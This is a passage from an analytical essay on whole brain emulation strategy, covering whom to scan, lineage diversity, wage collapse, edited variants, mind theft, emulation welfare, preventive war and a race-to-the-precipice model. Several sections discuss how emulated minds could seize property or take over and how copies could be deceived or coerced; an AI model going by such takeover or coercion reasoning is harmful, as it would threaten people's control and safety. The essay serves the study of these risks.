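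Their plan assumes that the volunteer survives and will need lifelong support. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so the candidates might be people who are close to death or willing to give up their biological lives. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers. Strictly excluding people with brain disease and setting an upper age limit would rule out many of those with the least to lose.

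Even months of observation can't show how somebody would behave with many copies of themselves. Shulman's tests could reveal more, but only after the scan. A careful project might therefore scan several people, test copies of each, and give important work only to the lineages that did well. It would have to decide in advance what it owed the others, who might have given up their bodies to be scanned and whose emulations might not be wanted.

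The people who choose whom to copy may not share these criteria. A security service would probably want someone obedient and ambitious on the service's behalf, and a company would probably want someone productive.

### Different people or more copies

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to begin with several people, ideally a team of AI safety researchers, in case one emulation goes rogue. A simple calculation gives some support to this. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of a hidden weakness that would lead them to overlook a treaty violation. A hundred inspectors copied from one person all have the weakness or all lack it, so there is a 10% chance that they overlook the violation. Three inspectors copied from three unrelated people overlook it only if all three have the weakness, which has a 0.1% chance.

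Different people are most useful when they watch one another in this way, and least useful when each can cause a catastrophe alone.

A count of emulations doesn't show how many different people they were copied from. If one lineage makes up 60% of the population and four others make up 10% each, the population is equivalent to 2.5 equal lineages by the calculation used earlier for unequal holders, whether there are a thousand emulations or a billion. This lack of variety could also hurt research. In a critique of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why innovators copied from a few humans wouldn't be too similar. If they were, they might also overlook the same dangers.

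If open access meant that somebody released the code together with one person's scan, there could soon be a hundred holders but only one lineage. Those holders might not be real rivals, because copies that cared more about one another than about their employers could cooperate across borders. A hundred governments that relied on such copies might all be employing the same superorganism. A selfish person's copies would be less likely to cooperate like this, but they would be worse employees in other ways.

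A public scan would also let anyone practice deceiving that person. An attacker could try 10,000 different lies, each on a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier attempts. If each lie had a one-in-10,000 chance of working, the attacker would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then use it on every copy in every government office. Defenders could run the same search and warn their copies, but they would then have to test the warned copies too.

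There is therefore a good reason to keep the scans of police and treaty inspectors secret even if the code is public. If only the code were published, other holders would have to find their own people to scan. That could add lineages, but at first only the richest holders could afford it. Cheaper scanning would probably increase diversity more than another million copies of someone whose emulation is already running.

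## Many altered copies in competition

Companies competing for customers would have a reason to alter their copies, whereas a ruler who wanted reliable guards would keep every copy the same. Even a slightly faster version is worth a great deal to a company that can run a million of it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the fullest account of emulations spread through a market. He assumes that emulations are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and that governments regulate them lightly, then applies standard economics to everything from wages to war. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will be useful in at least 10% of possible futures.

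### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asks what happens when a contract lawyer becomes an emulation and somebody offers to pay for a copy. Suppose, using invented prices, that lawyers earn $100 an hour, that employers hire 10,000 of them, and that the computer for one emulation costs $10 an hour. The lawyer thinks a copy's life would be worth living on $12 an hour, which pays for the computer and leaves $2 for everything else. At $100 an hour, a copy could easily repay a loan for its own computer, so investors will lend the money and the lawyer will agree to more copies.

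Each new copy competes with the others and pushes the wage down. If employers want twice as many lawyers whenever the wage halves, the wage falls to $12 when about 83,000 lawyers are working. Anyone who insists on $20 is out of a job by then, so nearly all 83,000 are copies of one person. Employers still spend $1 million an hour on lawyers, but five-sixths of it now pays for computers. This happens even if most people refuse to copy themselves, as long as a few are willing and don't agree among themselves to keep wages up.

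Small differences in ability also matter much more. Today, an engineer who is 10% more productive than a colleague may earn 10% more, but the colleague keeps a job because nobody can work in two places at once. If both were emulations on computers that cost $10 an hour, the better one might make eleven parts an hour and the other ten. The better engineer's copies could then sell parts at 95 cents each and earn $10.45 an hour. At that price the colleague would earn $9.50, less than the computer costs. According to passages from the book on Econlib, employers would also no longer pay much extra for talent, since the best lawyers would be as plentiful as anyone else, so they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

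Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about four times the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 people have been emulated and editors have found 1,000 useful changes to make to the emulations. His estimate assumes cheap hardware. At the 2026 memo's prices, an emulation costs about $40,000 an hour, and even if computing becomes 450 times cheaper by 2048, it will cost about $90 an hour. At that price, emulations might find work as lawyers but would not find it as janitors.

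Hanson also expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulation arrived. AI has advanced much faster, and AI workers need a tiny fraction of the hardware that emulations would need, so emulations may never do many of the jobs the book describes. The book's economics would still apply to any work for which people wanted a human mind, perhaps because they trusted it more.

### How variants arise and which ones spread

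Hanson expects editing to be crude, because nobody will understand the brain well enough to redesign it. An editor might enlarge or shrink a brain region, or weaken someone's interest in art, sex or parenting. But a company can find useful edits without knowing why they work, by making a thousand differently edited copies, giving them all the same task and keeping the one that does best.

Training can work in the same way. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different ways of learning a skill, then keep only the most successful version. If output after training has a standard deviation of 10%, the best of a thousand copies will on average be about 32% more productive than a typical one. Hanson concludes that employers will want as much variation as possible among trainees and as little as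 possible among workers.

A test like this measures only output. If the winning copy did better because it had stopped caring about its friends, or about whether the product was safe, the company would copy that change a million times too. The 1994 article also mentions harsher experiments, in which someone uses the equivalent of drugs or torture to change a copy's values, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. Hanson doesn't advocate this and suspects ordinary human variety will make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would probably do it if it worked.

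Variants would also appear without any editing. Hanson suggests that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to differ from the rest. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that error-checking can make every copy exact but can't stop people from changing as they learn and mature. Preventing that might require a completely static society, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

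In the long run, Hanson expects competition to favour emulations whose choices bring their lineage the highest return on its investments. These emulations would accept low pay, find a hard life worth living and not mind much when a copy is deleted. They would rarely raise children, because copying an adult is cheaper. Emulations that dislike being one of many would fall behind, and those that make copies just for company would eventually fall behind too, because they would run out of money. Leisure would last only to the extent that it made emulations work better.

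The first people to alter their own emulations may also be unusually willing to take risks. Early scanning will destroy the brain and may often fail, which will deter cautious people. Most changes made without understanding the brain will make it worse, so anyone searching for improvements must create and discard many broken versions of themselves. People who find that horrifying won't do it, and those who remain probably won't be the ones who worry most about whether their values will survive.

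A monopoly on the technology could partly offset this. A single project could choose cautious volunteers, perhaps people already close to death. It could also leave long gaps between rounds of editing, so that each new version has time to check its values for unwanted changes. If ten holders were competing, any one could skip the gaps and pull ahead, so all ten would have to agree to go slowly. But a monopoly helps only if its owner is careful, and it brings back the full danger of domination.

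### What competition could remove

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could ruin the future without a war or an accident. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to connect parts of different minds. An emulation that hires an arithmetic module no longer needs to know arithmetic, and it can hire other modules to choose its words or run its personal life. Those who still do all this themselves are less efficient and gradually lose ground. In the end the economy might be rich but consist of modules that work together very efficiently and aren't conscious, so nobody would enjoy the wealth.

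In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games and friendship disappear because they bring in too little income. The workers are left with repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play would survive among emulations just because it is a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can grow one, and a joke or a poem may advertise a quick mind in the same way. But first, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulations don't need mates to reproduce. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its abilities with less effort than a poem would take. Third, some displays have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

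The speed of the change depends on how large an advantage joyless emulations have. Suppose that every three weeks, the number of emulations with hobbies doubles, while the number without hobbies multiplies by 2.4, a 20% advantage. If those without hobbies start as 1% of the population, they make up half of it after about a year and a half. With a 5% advantage, they need more than five years. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two by the calendar, so small advantages might not have time to matter.

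If hardware could keep up with the growth in the faster case, there would by then be over 30 million times as many emulations with hobbies as at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if their share kept falling, because the resources that went to joyless workers could have supported better lives. That seems harsh for a world with so many more happy people in it. His view is more convincing once growth stops, because a computer that runs a joyless worker then can't run anybody else.

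Bostrom argues that preventing joyless variants from appearing wouldn't solve the problem, because some people alive today would give up leisure and copy themselves as often as they could. A free market might not protect other ways of life either. The more productive variants could rob their rivals or influence governments in their own favour, and people's values could change over generations. A million people might all want happy emulations to exist in the distant future, yet each could leave the expense to the others.

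Bostrom therefore suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. A country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous countries, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain the policy, although the singleton could be as limited as a stable alliance that enforces a few rules. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wages would similarly put a country at a disadvantage, and that business owners would evade them by running hidden copies of themselves, so the law might need draconian enforcement.

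Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario is likely, only that there is no strong reason to assume things will go well. The outsourcing scenario requires a detailed understanding of how minds can be separated into parts. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity makes emulations unlikely to lose any major human ability, and he expects the upload era to end once people can substantially reorganise minds. The endless work scenario could come much sooner, because it requires only choosing which existing people to copy and some crude editing.

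### Would it be stable and worth living in?

Hanson hopes that biological humans will live in this economy as pensioners do today. They would earn no wages, but they could own shares, land and loans that rose quickly in value. In 1994 he compared the fear of an uprising to the fear that short people might kill all the tall people tonight. He argued that short people don't do this partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because blond people might be next. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he advised people to live, work and trade with emulations, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

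In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that fast emulations would live through a lot of history in a single human year. He supposed that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. With about a hundred generations in a human year, the chance that at least one of them does so is around 40%. Hanson answered that his book offered only "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry.

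Caplan's figure of 0.5% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. If laws and habits grew stronger with age and halved the risk every ten generations, the total would be only about 10%, however long the arrangement lasted. Competition could also raise the risk by favouring variants that care less about humans. Still, the calculation shows that Hanson's comparison with short people needs to hold for thousands of years of the emulations' experience, which is longer than any property system has lasted.

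Caplan (2016) also doubts that emulations would be free, arguing that most humans, and therefore most courts, wouldn't regard them as people. Humans would choose whose brains to copy and could choose docile ones. Past slave owners often didn't know how much work a person could do, so harsh quotas led to a lot of useless punishment. An owner of emulations could find out by threatening a few dozen copies with death, then demand the same output from the rest.

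Caplan was answering Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, which argued that most jobs are too complex to be controlled by threats, because slavery hurts motivation and workers have many chances for sabotage. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, argues that the most productive people alive are not remotely docile or robotic. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and succeeded quickly. Their success shows that people can do difficult work under terror, but not that these scientists would have done worse without it.

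Hanson has a better argument in low wages, which leave an owner little to gain by not paying a copy. In the lawyer example, an owner who paid a copy nothing would save at most $2 an hour, and would have to pay for guards out of that. When lawyers earned $100, the saving would have been $90. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, adds that humans would find it hard to supervise such fast workers. An emulation running a thousand times faster than its owner would experience almost three years between daily inspections. But the owner could hire an equally fast emulation to oversee it.

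The historical evidence in this debate is weak. Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that parts of the review were wrong, and the 1860 census shows that nearly a third of the people in the slave states were slaves. Hanson's most important concession is that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved one productive emulation, copies of it could fill every job in which slavery was profitable. Hanson is probably right that most emulations wouldn't be slaves, but a small share could still be a very large number. Hanson estimates that 0.3% of people today are slaves, and the same share of a billion emulations would be three million.

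Hanson expects the free majority to find life worth living because productive people tend to be happier, and because virtual worlds can be beautiful and free of hunger, sickness and pain. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns readers not to judge by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, because the typical worker might like working. But the link between happiness and productivity comes from people who can rest, change jobs and go home, and it may not hold for emulated people whose employers have edited them and who would lose their computers if they slowed down.

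### Stolen and mistreated copies

Mind theft means copying an emulation without permission. Unlike the theft of computing time, it takes no machine from the victim, who may never learn of it. Hanson thinks some emulations would let anyone copy and run them, but that most would fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and the loss of what they had invested in their skills. Hanson wrote in the 1994 article that a single stolen copy could become millions of slaves "in various hidden corners". Hanson therefore expects emulations to use operating systems with mathematically proven security. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and might refuse to travel as data.

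The size of early emulations would give them some protection against theft. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about a month, and a careful owner should notice the transfer. Size gives no such protection if the owner has published the brain database.

Anyone with that file, the code and enough hardware could run a copy of the person. They could question the copy about passwords, friends and relatives, and restart it from the saved state if it refused to answer. They could also edit it, sell its labour, or hurt it for pleasure. Low wages would discourage people from keeping slaves for profit, but not from cruelty. Karnofsky warns that if server owners are allowed to run any digital person, people could make and abuse copies of anyone whose file is public. Whoever controls a virtual world could also make violence inside it impossible, so Karnofsky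 thinks it is very important to enforce basic rights for digital people.

Hanson's reasons for expecting peace and decent treatment don't apply to hidden copies. A copy on a private server has no friends outside, no property and no way to strike or rebel, so its safety depends on other people caring enough to look for it.

"Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, imagines what might follow. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first person to become a working brain image. At first he controls who may copy the file. Then laboratories share it without permission, and American courts decide that he has no right to stop them. Users find that the copies cooperate best if they believe it is still 2033, shortly after the scan. By the end, copies of him have lived more than 150 billion years in total, mostly at work. The story illustrates a weakness in consent. The volunteer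 agrees once, based on what he knows that year, and every copy must live with the decision in conditions he couldn't have foreseen. As fiction, the story is not evidence that this will happen.

Whether this is a moral catastrophe depends on whether the copies can suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as writing that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail has the same cruel impulse.

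Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a 2013 talk in which Sandberg suggested assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the original, so an emulated mouse would get virtual painkillers. Giving them needlessly would waste a little effort, but researchers who wrongly assumed that the mouse felt nothing could torture it millions of times. The argument is stronger for humans, because an emulation that says it is in pain produces the words by the same internal process as a person does. Caplan thinks emulations would feel nothing. But the threats in his argument would work only on copies that acted as though they dreaded pain, and Sandberg's principle would protect those copies.

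Careful developers could mistreat emulations too. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before reaching a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before thinking coherently. To make Emma safe, the company confines her, surveils her and changes her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that developers should delay creating such minds until they can avoid these wrongs.

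This affects what a project should release. If it publishes only the code, each group that uses it has to get its own emulation working and may create and discard many damaged minds in the process. Publishing one finished emulation would avoid this, but anyone who downloaded the file could do whatever they wanted to the person in it. A volunteer who fully understood that risk might still agree, though it is hard to see how anyone could be sure the volunteer had understood it.

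### Does variety make emulations safer?

Variety helps treaty inspectors catch one another's oversights, but where one person can cause a catastrophe alone, the outcome depends on the worst individual. Editing could make the worst individuals much more common without changing the average. Suppose that willingness to cause a catastrophe follows a bell curve, and that only people at least four standard deviations above the average would do it, which is about one person in 32,000. If careless editing widens the spread by a quarter, about one in 1,500 edited variants would be that willing. The chance that a group of a thousand includes at least one such person would rise from 3% to about 50%.

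Competition would also remove much of the protection that variety offers. A company might experiment with 10,000 variants, any of which could be dangerous, and then fill every job with copies of the one that did best. Those workers would all have the same blind spots. Rival companies that tested for the same kind of output might also choose variants with similar faults, even if they emulated different people.

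Uncontrolled variety therefore probably raises the overall risk, unless causing a catastrophe would require so many people that others could stop the few who wanted one. A few unrelated people who have passed long tests would provide most of the protection against shared failure, with far fewer dangerous individuals. Releasing the code with a single person's scan would add no unrelated people but would let thousands of strangers make untested variants.

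## Open access and conflict between states

States could fight over whole brain emulation before anyone has a working emulation. A government that expects a rival to develop one first has to decide whether to race the rival, steal its technology or attack it, and the decision depends partly on what the government thinks the winner will do. One proposal is for a single project to keep the code and scans to itself and use its lead to prepare for what comes next. At the opposite extreme, another proposal would give everyone the code and scans at the same time.

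### What a lead could buy

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that a project with a lead in emulation should use it to work out how to build AI safely. Salamon is mainly worried about advanced AI built in an arms race, where anyone who takes time over safety may lose. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union. If a project had the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a person thinks, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety while everyone else was still trying to produce a first emulation.

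At five times human speed, about the most that the hardware of 2026 allows, the same four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years of working time. That would still help with research that has to happen in sequence, but the total amount of work would be small. Twenty-one emulations, roughly what 1% of the world's AI chips could run, would do 420 years of work in that time. A team of 105 ordinary researchers would do as much in the same four years, without the $29 billion worth of rented chips that the emulations would need.

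Experiments would also hold fast emulations back. A computer run that takes a day would feel like almost three years to an emulation thinking a thousand times faster. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because the AI programs they were testing would seem to run more slowly and be easier to keep track of. But the project would also have 4,000 subjective years for theory and only four years of computer time to test it.

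The plan also needs a leader who will spend the time on safety. Salamon calls emulation an unstable state because emulated researchers could build advanced AI sooner than human ones, and copies of one person might take over by hacking or economic means. The American lead in nuclear weapons is not a reassuring precedent, since the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) suggests in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that President Truman's nuclear threats may have pushed Soviet troops out of the Azerbaijan region of northern Iran in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

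Salamon thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances but is least sure that it can arrive before advanced AI, because better hardware, scanning and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case weak and finds most of the value in a narrow scenario where a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. That seems right, given how far ahead AI now is. But governments that could agree on such a moratorium would have much less need for one project to get ahead of the others.

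### Why rivals might not wait

A rival that expects the 4,000 years to happen has a strong reason to prevent them. Waltz distinguishes a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a weaker enemy from growing strong, from a pre-emptive strike, which it makes because it thinks an attack is coming. Emulation would mainly give states a reason for preventive attacks, because rivals would expect to be at the leading state's mercy in a few years, even if it had no plan to attack anyone.

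A simple calculation shows what they would weigh. Let q be the chance that the project ends in domination if nobody interferes, k the chance that an attack stops it, L the rival's loss under domination and C the full cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Attacking pays if

q × k × L > C

With q at 30%, as before, and k at 50%, the rival gains from any attack in which it loses less than 15% of what it would lose under domination. It would almost certainly lose more than that in a nuclear war, and the countries most likely to lead in emulation already have nuclear weapons. Their rivals would therefore probably choose quieter methods, such as bribing staff, corrupting the scans or cutting off the supply of chips.

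Theft is even more attractive, because the thief also gets an emulation. Soviet spies helped shorten the American nuclear lead in the 1940s. If a rival stole the emulation's files after six months, emulations running at five times human speed would have experienced the lead as 2.5 years, and those running at a thousand times human speed as 500 years. A leader that expects theft also has a reason to use its advantage quickly, which is the opposite of what Salamon hopes for.

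Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Waltz recalls a speech in which Francis Matthews, Truman's navy secretary, seemed to favour starting a war to force other countries to keep the peace. Both superpowers considered bombing China's early nuclear programme. In 1960 President Nasser of Egypt threatened to attack if he became sure that Israel was building a bomb. By Waltz's account, no state carried out such a strike until June 1981, when Israel bombed a nuclear facility in Iraq. Waltz thinks the strike achieved little, because it made Arab states more determined to build a bomb and won Iraq support from some of them.

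Such strikes have since become less rare. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Syria nor Iran was known to have a finished weapon, which fits Waltz's view that preventive strikes are hard to imagine once the target might be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Early attacks could be more tempting against emulation projects than against nuclear programmes. A country that loses a reactor needs years to replace it, while an emulation project that loses a data centre can restart from a backup as soon as it finds other chips. Once the finished brain database exists in several places, bombing is nearly useless. A rival that wanted to stop the project by force would have to act earlier, while the project still depended on a few scanning laboratories and there was much weaker evidence that it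 would succeed.

### How openness changes the incentives

Open access to both the code and the scans would lower both q and k. With ten equal holders, q is 3% by the earlier formula for domination, and an attacker who destroys one project leaves nine others running. If k falls to 5%, an attack is worth 0.15% of the loss under domination, a hundredth of what it was worth before. States would also have no reason to steal the code or scans, and less reason to fear a rival's secret breakthrough.

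In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom finds similar benefits for AI. Open code makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the technology. It also leaves less for a government to seize, because the work is spread across many groups and countries. Openness about what a project can do makes seizure easier, because the government can see when to step in.

But openness also shortens the leading developer's lead. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI is working. A developer with a four-year lead would still be ahead after that delay, but one with a two-month lead would not. If enough groups are close behind, at least one of them will probably run its AI without the mechanism. A safety measure that made an AI run a hundred times slower would cause the same problem.

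An emulation project might need six months to test copies of the first volunteer before giving them any power. It might also want to keep all the brain's weak synapses until someone had shown that deleting them was harmless, which could double the number of chips each copy needed. Either precaution would be hard to maintain if a competitor had the same files and was willing to skip it.

Once everyone has the same code, hardware determines who is ahead. Bostrom notes that this would tie influence to existing wealth and power, which some people may prefer to seeing a lucky laboratory win. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, however, openness helps small groups, because they can add that idea to the shared work without having to discover the rest themselves.

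Once an emulation was finished, countries with more chips would have a very large advantage. The world's chips could run 2,100 emulations. If these were divided among countries in proportion to their shares of the AI computing capacity added since 2022, the United States could run about 1,500 and China about 210. A Chinese government might reasonably see the release of the code as an American victory. It could respond by buying or smuggling more chips, or by threatening the factories that supply its rival. Sharing the code would not settle this dispute, because a chip that one state is using is not available to another.

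Bostrom also warns against assuming that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from one open template could all have the same flaw. Even if they balanced one another for a while, humans might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding with whichever strong state was winning. Openness also makes a singleton less likely, and a singleton might be needed to prevent a weapon's use if attack turns out to be much easier than defence. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the political effects of openness increase existential risk on balance. A reader who fears permanent tyranny more than a failure of coordination could accept all these points and still disagree with that conclusion.

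### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build the first AI. Each of the n teams has a random ability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

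A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice as large as the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

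Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

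s = µ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. Each of two teams expects to win half the time and so has a good deal at stake, while each of ten expects to lose the race anyway.

If every team knows the others' abilities, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is at least Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth the extra danger as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), so in a crowded race the leader usually has a close rival and takes fewer precautions.

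In another case, each team knows only its own ability. A team with ability x then chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that exceeds 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases when µ is 2.

| Enmity and knowledge | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
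| e = 1, each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| e = 1, everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| e = 0.5, nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| e = 0.5, each team knows its own | 19% | 44% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, everyone knows everyone's | 23% | 45% | 65% |

Disaster is least likely throughout when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that can't see a close rival isn't frightened into cutting corners. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, but it can lower it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner among five is rarely a weak team. With ten teams it rises to 17%, since by then even strong teams are cutting corners.

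### How well the model fits emulation

Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for AI, but they think it could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Emulation projects would face the same trade-off between speed and safety, since a project could save years by choosing its volunteer in a hurry, skipping animal tests or neglecting the security of its files.

A large advantage for the winner is less certain. If the first emulation needs 20,000 chips, its owner has one very expensive worker. The advantage is large only if a big hardware overhang lets the winner run thousands of copies within weeks.

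The disaster is the part of the comparison with an AI race that fits emulations worst. A badly made AI might be very capable and hostile, whereas a badly made emulation would more likely be confused or unable to speak, which could be terrible for that person but would hardly threaten anyone else. Dangerous mistakes would come from copying the wrong person or from careless editing. These mistakes are more likely in the race after the first emulation is made, when holders compete to have the most copies and the most productive variants, or use their emulations to build better AI. Giving everyone a finished emulation on the same day would end the race to make the first one and start this second race with as many competitors as possible.

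Emulation teams would probably know more about one another than they do in the model's safest case. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were effectively ignorant even of their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was. An emulation project is easier to follow, because rivals could count its microscopes and the neurons it had proofread, and later notice its use of 40 megawatts of electricity. Open research would make this easier still. In the model, such knowledge raises the danger, but states can hardly agree on limits if they know nothing about each other's programmes. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

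Shared code would also make the teams more alike in ability, which means a smaller µ in the model. When every team knows the others' abilities, the danger for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio of µ to the enmity between them, e. If openness halves µ, it must therefore also halve e to keep the risk the same, and it must reduce e further if it also brings in new teams.

Open access might bring e in the model close to 0, removing the reason to race, if the losers were sure of getting the results. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits have less reason to put speed before safety. But he also points out that a project that can become secret later has not credibly committed itself to sharing. The worst arrangement would therefore be open research that everyone expects to become secret just before the last step, because it would produce many evenly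 matched teams, each convinced that the winner will keep everything.

The model only covers enmity up to 1. Some governments may hate each other more than that, in which case they would prefer a disaster to their rival's victory. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thinks hostility between countries could also lead to worse motives and errors of judgement when they build AI. Tomasik adds that publicising the arms race too openly may be unwise because it could speed the race up. Telling defence ministries that a four-year lead is worth 4,000 years could carry the same risk.

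### What nuclear weapons can and can't teach

People have debated for decades whether a dangerous technology is safer in more hands. Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is better than either no spread or rapid spread. He reasoned that leaders often gamble on conventional wars they are unsure of winning, but become cautious when they are unsure of surviving a nuclear one. A state needs only a few weapons to have this effect, because an attacker who might miss even one has to think about losing a city. Waltz imagines a small country that hides ten real warheads among ten dummies. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not promise 100%.

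Waltz and Scott Sagan debate the question at length in a later book, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. In his chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan lists three conditions for stable deterrence: no state launches a preventive war while its rival is still building a bomb, both sides can retaliate after being hit first, and neither side's weapons go off by accident or without permission. Waltz expects governments to meet these conditions because doing so is obviously in their interest. Sagan replies that the weapons are controlled by military organisations, which follow routines, protect their own interests and often lose sight of the larger goal. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes the phrase "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations".

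Sagan gives several reasons why military officers view preventive war more favorably than civilians do. Officers are more likely to think that war is inevitable and therefore better fought now. They are trained to define victory as defeating the enemy, and they prefer offensive plans because these let them choose the time and place. They also tend not to plan for the years after a war, which they regard as a job for politicians. Reason's *Learning to Love the Bomb* notes that American military planners urged both Truman and Eisenhower to launch preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Both presidents declined, which supports Sagan's view of officers and the importance he places on civilian control.

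Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is the best evidence for Waltz. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely Sagan is to be right even once.

Even if Waltz is right about bombs, his argument gives little support to open emulation because it depends on a slow spread. By his count, only seven countries joined the nuclear club in its first 35 years, and they had time to learn what the weapons allowed them to do. A published emulation file could reach every state with enough chips in the same week.

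Waltz's argument also relies on the fact that missiles don't fight each other, so a better missile doesn't make an old one useless. A country with twenty missiles can therefore deter a country with thousands. By contrast, when Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, older battleships became obsolete because they would have had to fight it. Emulations are more like battleships, since they compete directly as engineers, hackers and strategists, and the side with 1,500 good ones has a real advantage over the side with 210.

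An emulation doesn't destroy cities, so owning one does not by itself deter anybody. Existing nuclear weapons would still deter attacks unless the leading state's emulations found a way to locate submarines or shoot down missiles. If they did, a weaker state would get little protection from having a few emulations of its own. Deterrence also requires a target for retaliation, and Waltz argues that rulers are cautious because they have a country to lose. A private group running stolen copies on rented machines may have nothing that anyone can threaten, and a superorganism might accept the loss of nine-tenths of its members.

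Sagan's side of the argument applies better to emulations because it concerns organisations rather than the physics of a weapon. A ministry that downloaded its first emulations would have had no time to develop rules for them. A general staff could also see a rival's scanning laboratory as a target for preventive attack, much as earlier staffs saw rivals' reactors.

### Between a monopoly and a free download

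Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams. When every team knows the others' abilities, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers it to 45%, and doing both lowers it to 23%. Bostrom's suggestions for reducing enmity include joint research ventures, pledges to collaborate and shares in one another's companies. These weaken the motive for racing because a loser can profit from a rival's success, and they don't increase the number of groups that hold the emulation files. They work better for companies than for states, because a government that fears conquest won't feel much safer if it owns shares in its rival's companies.

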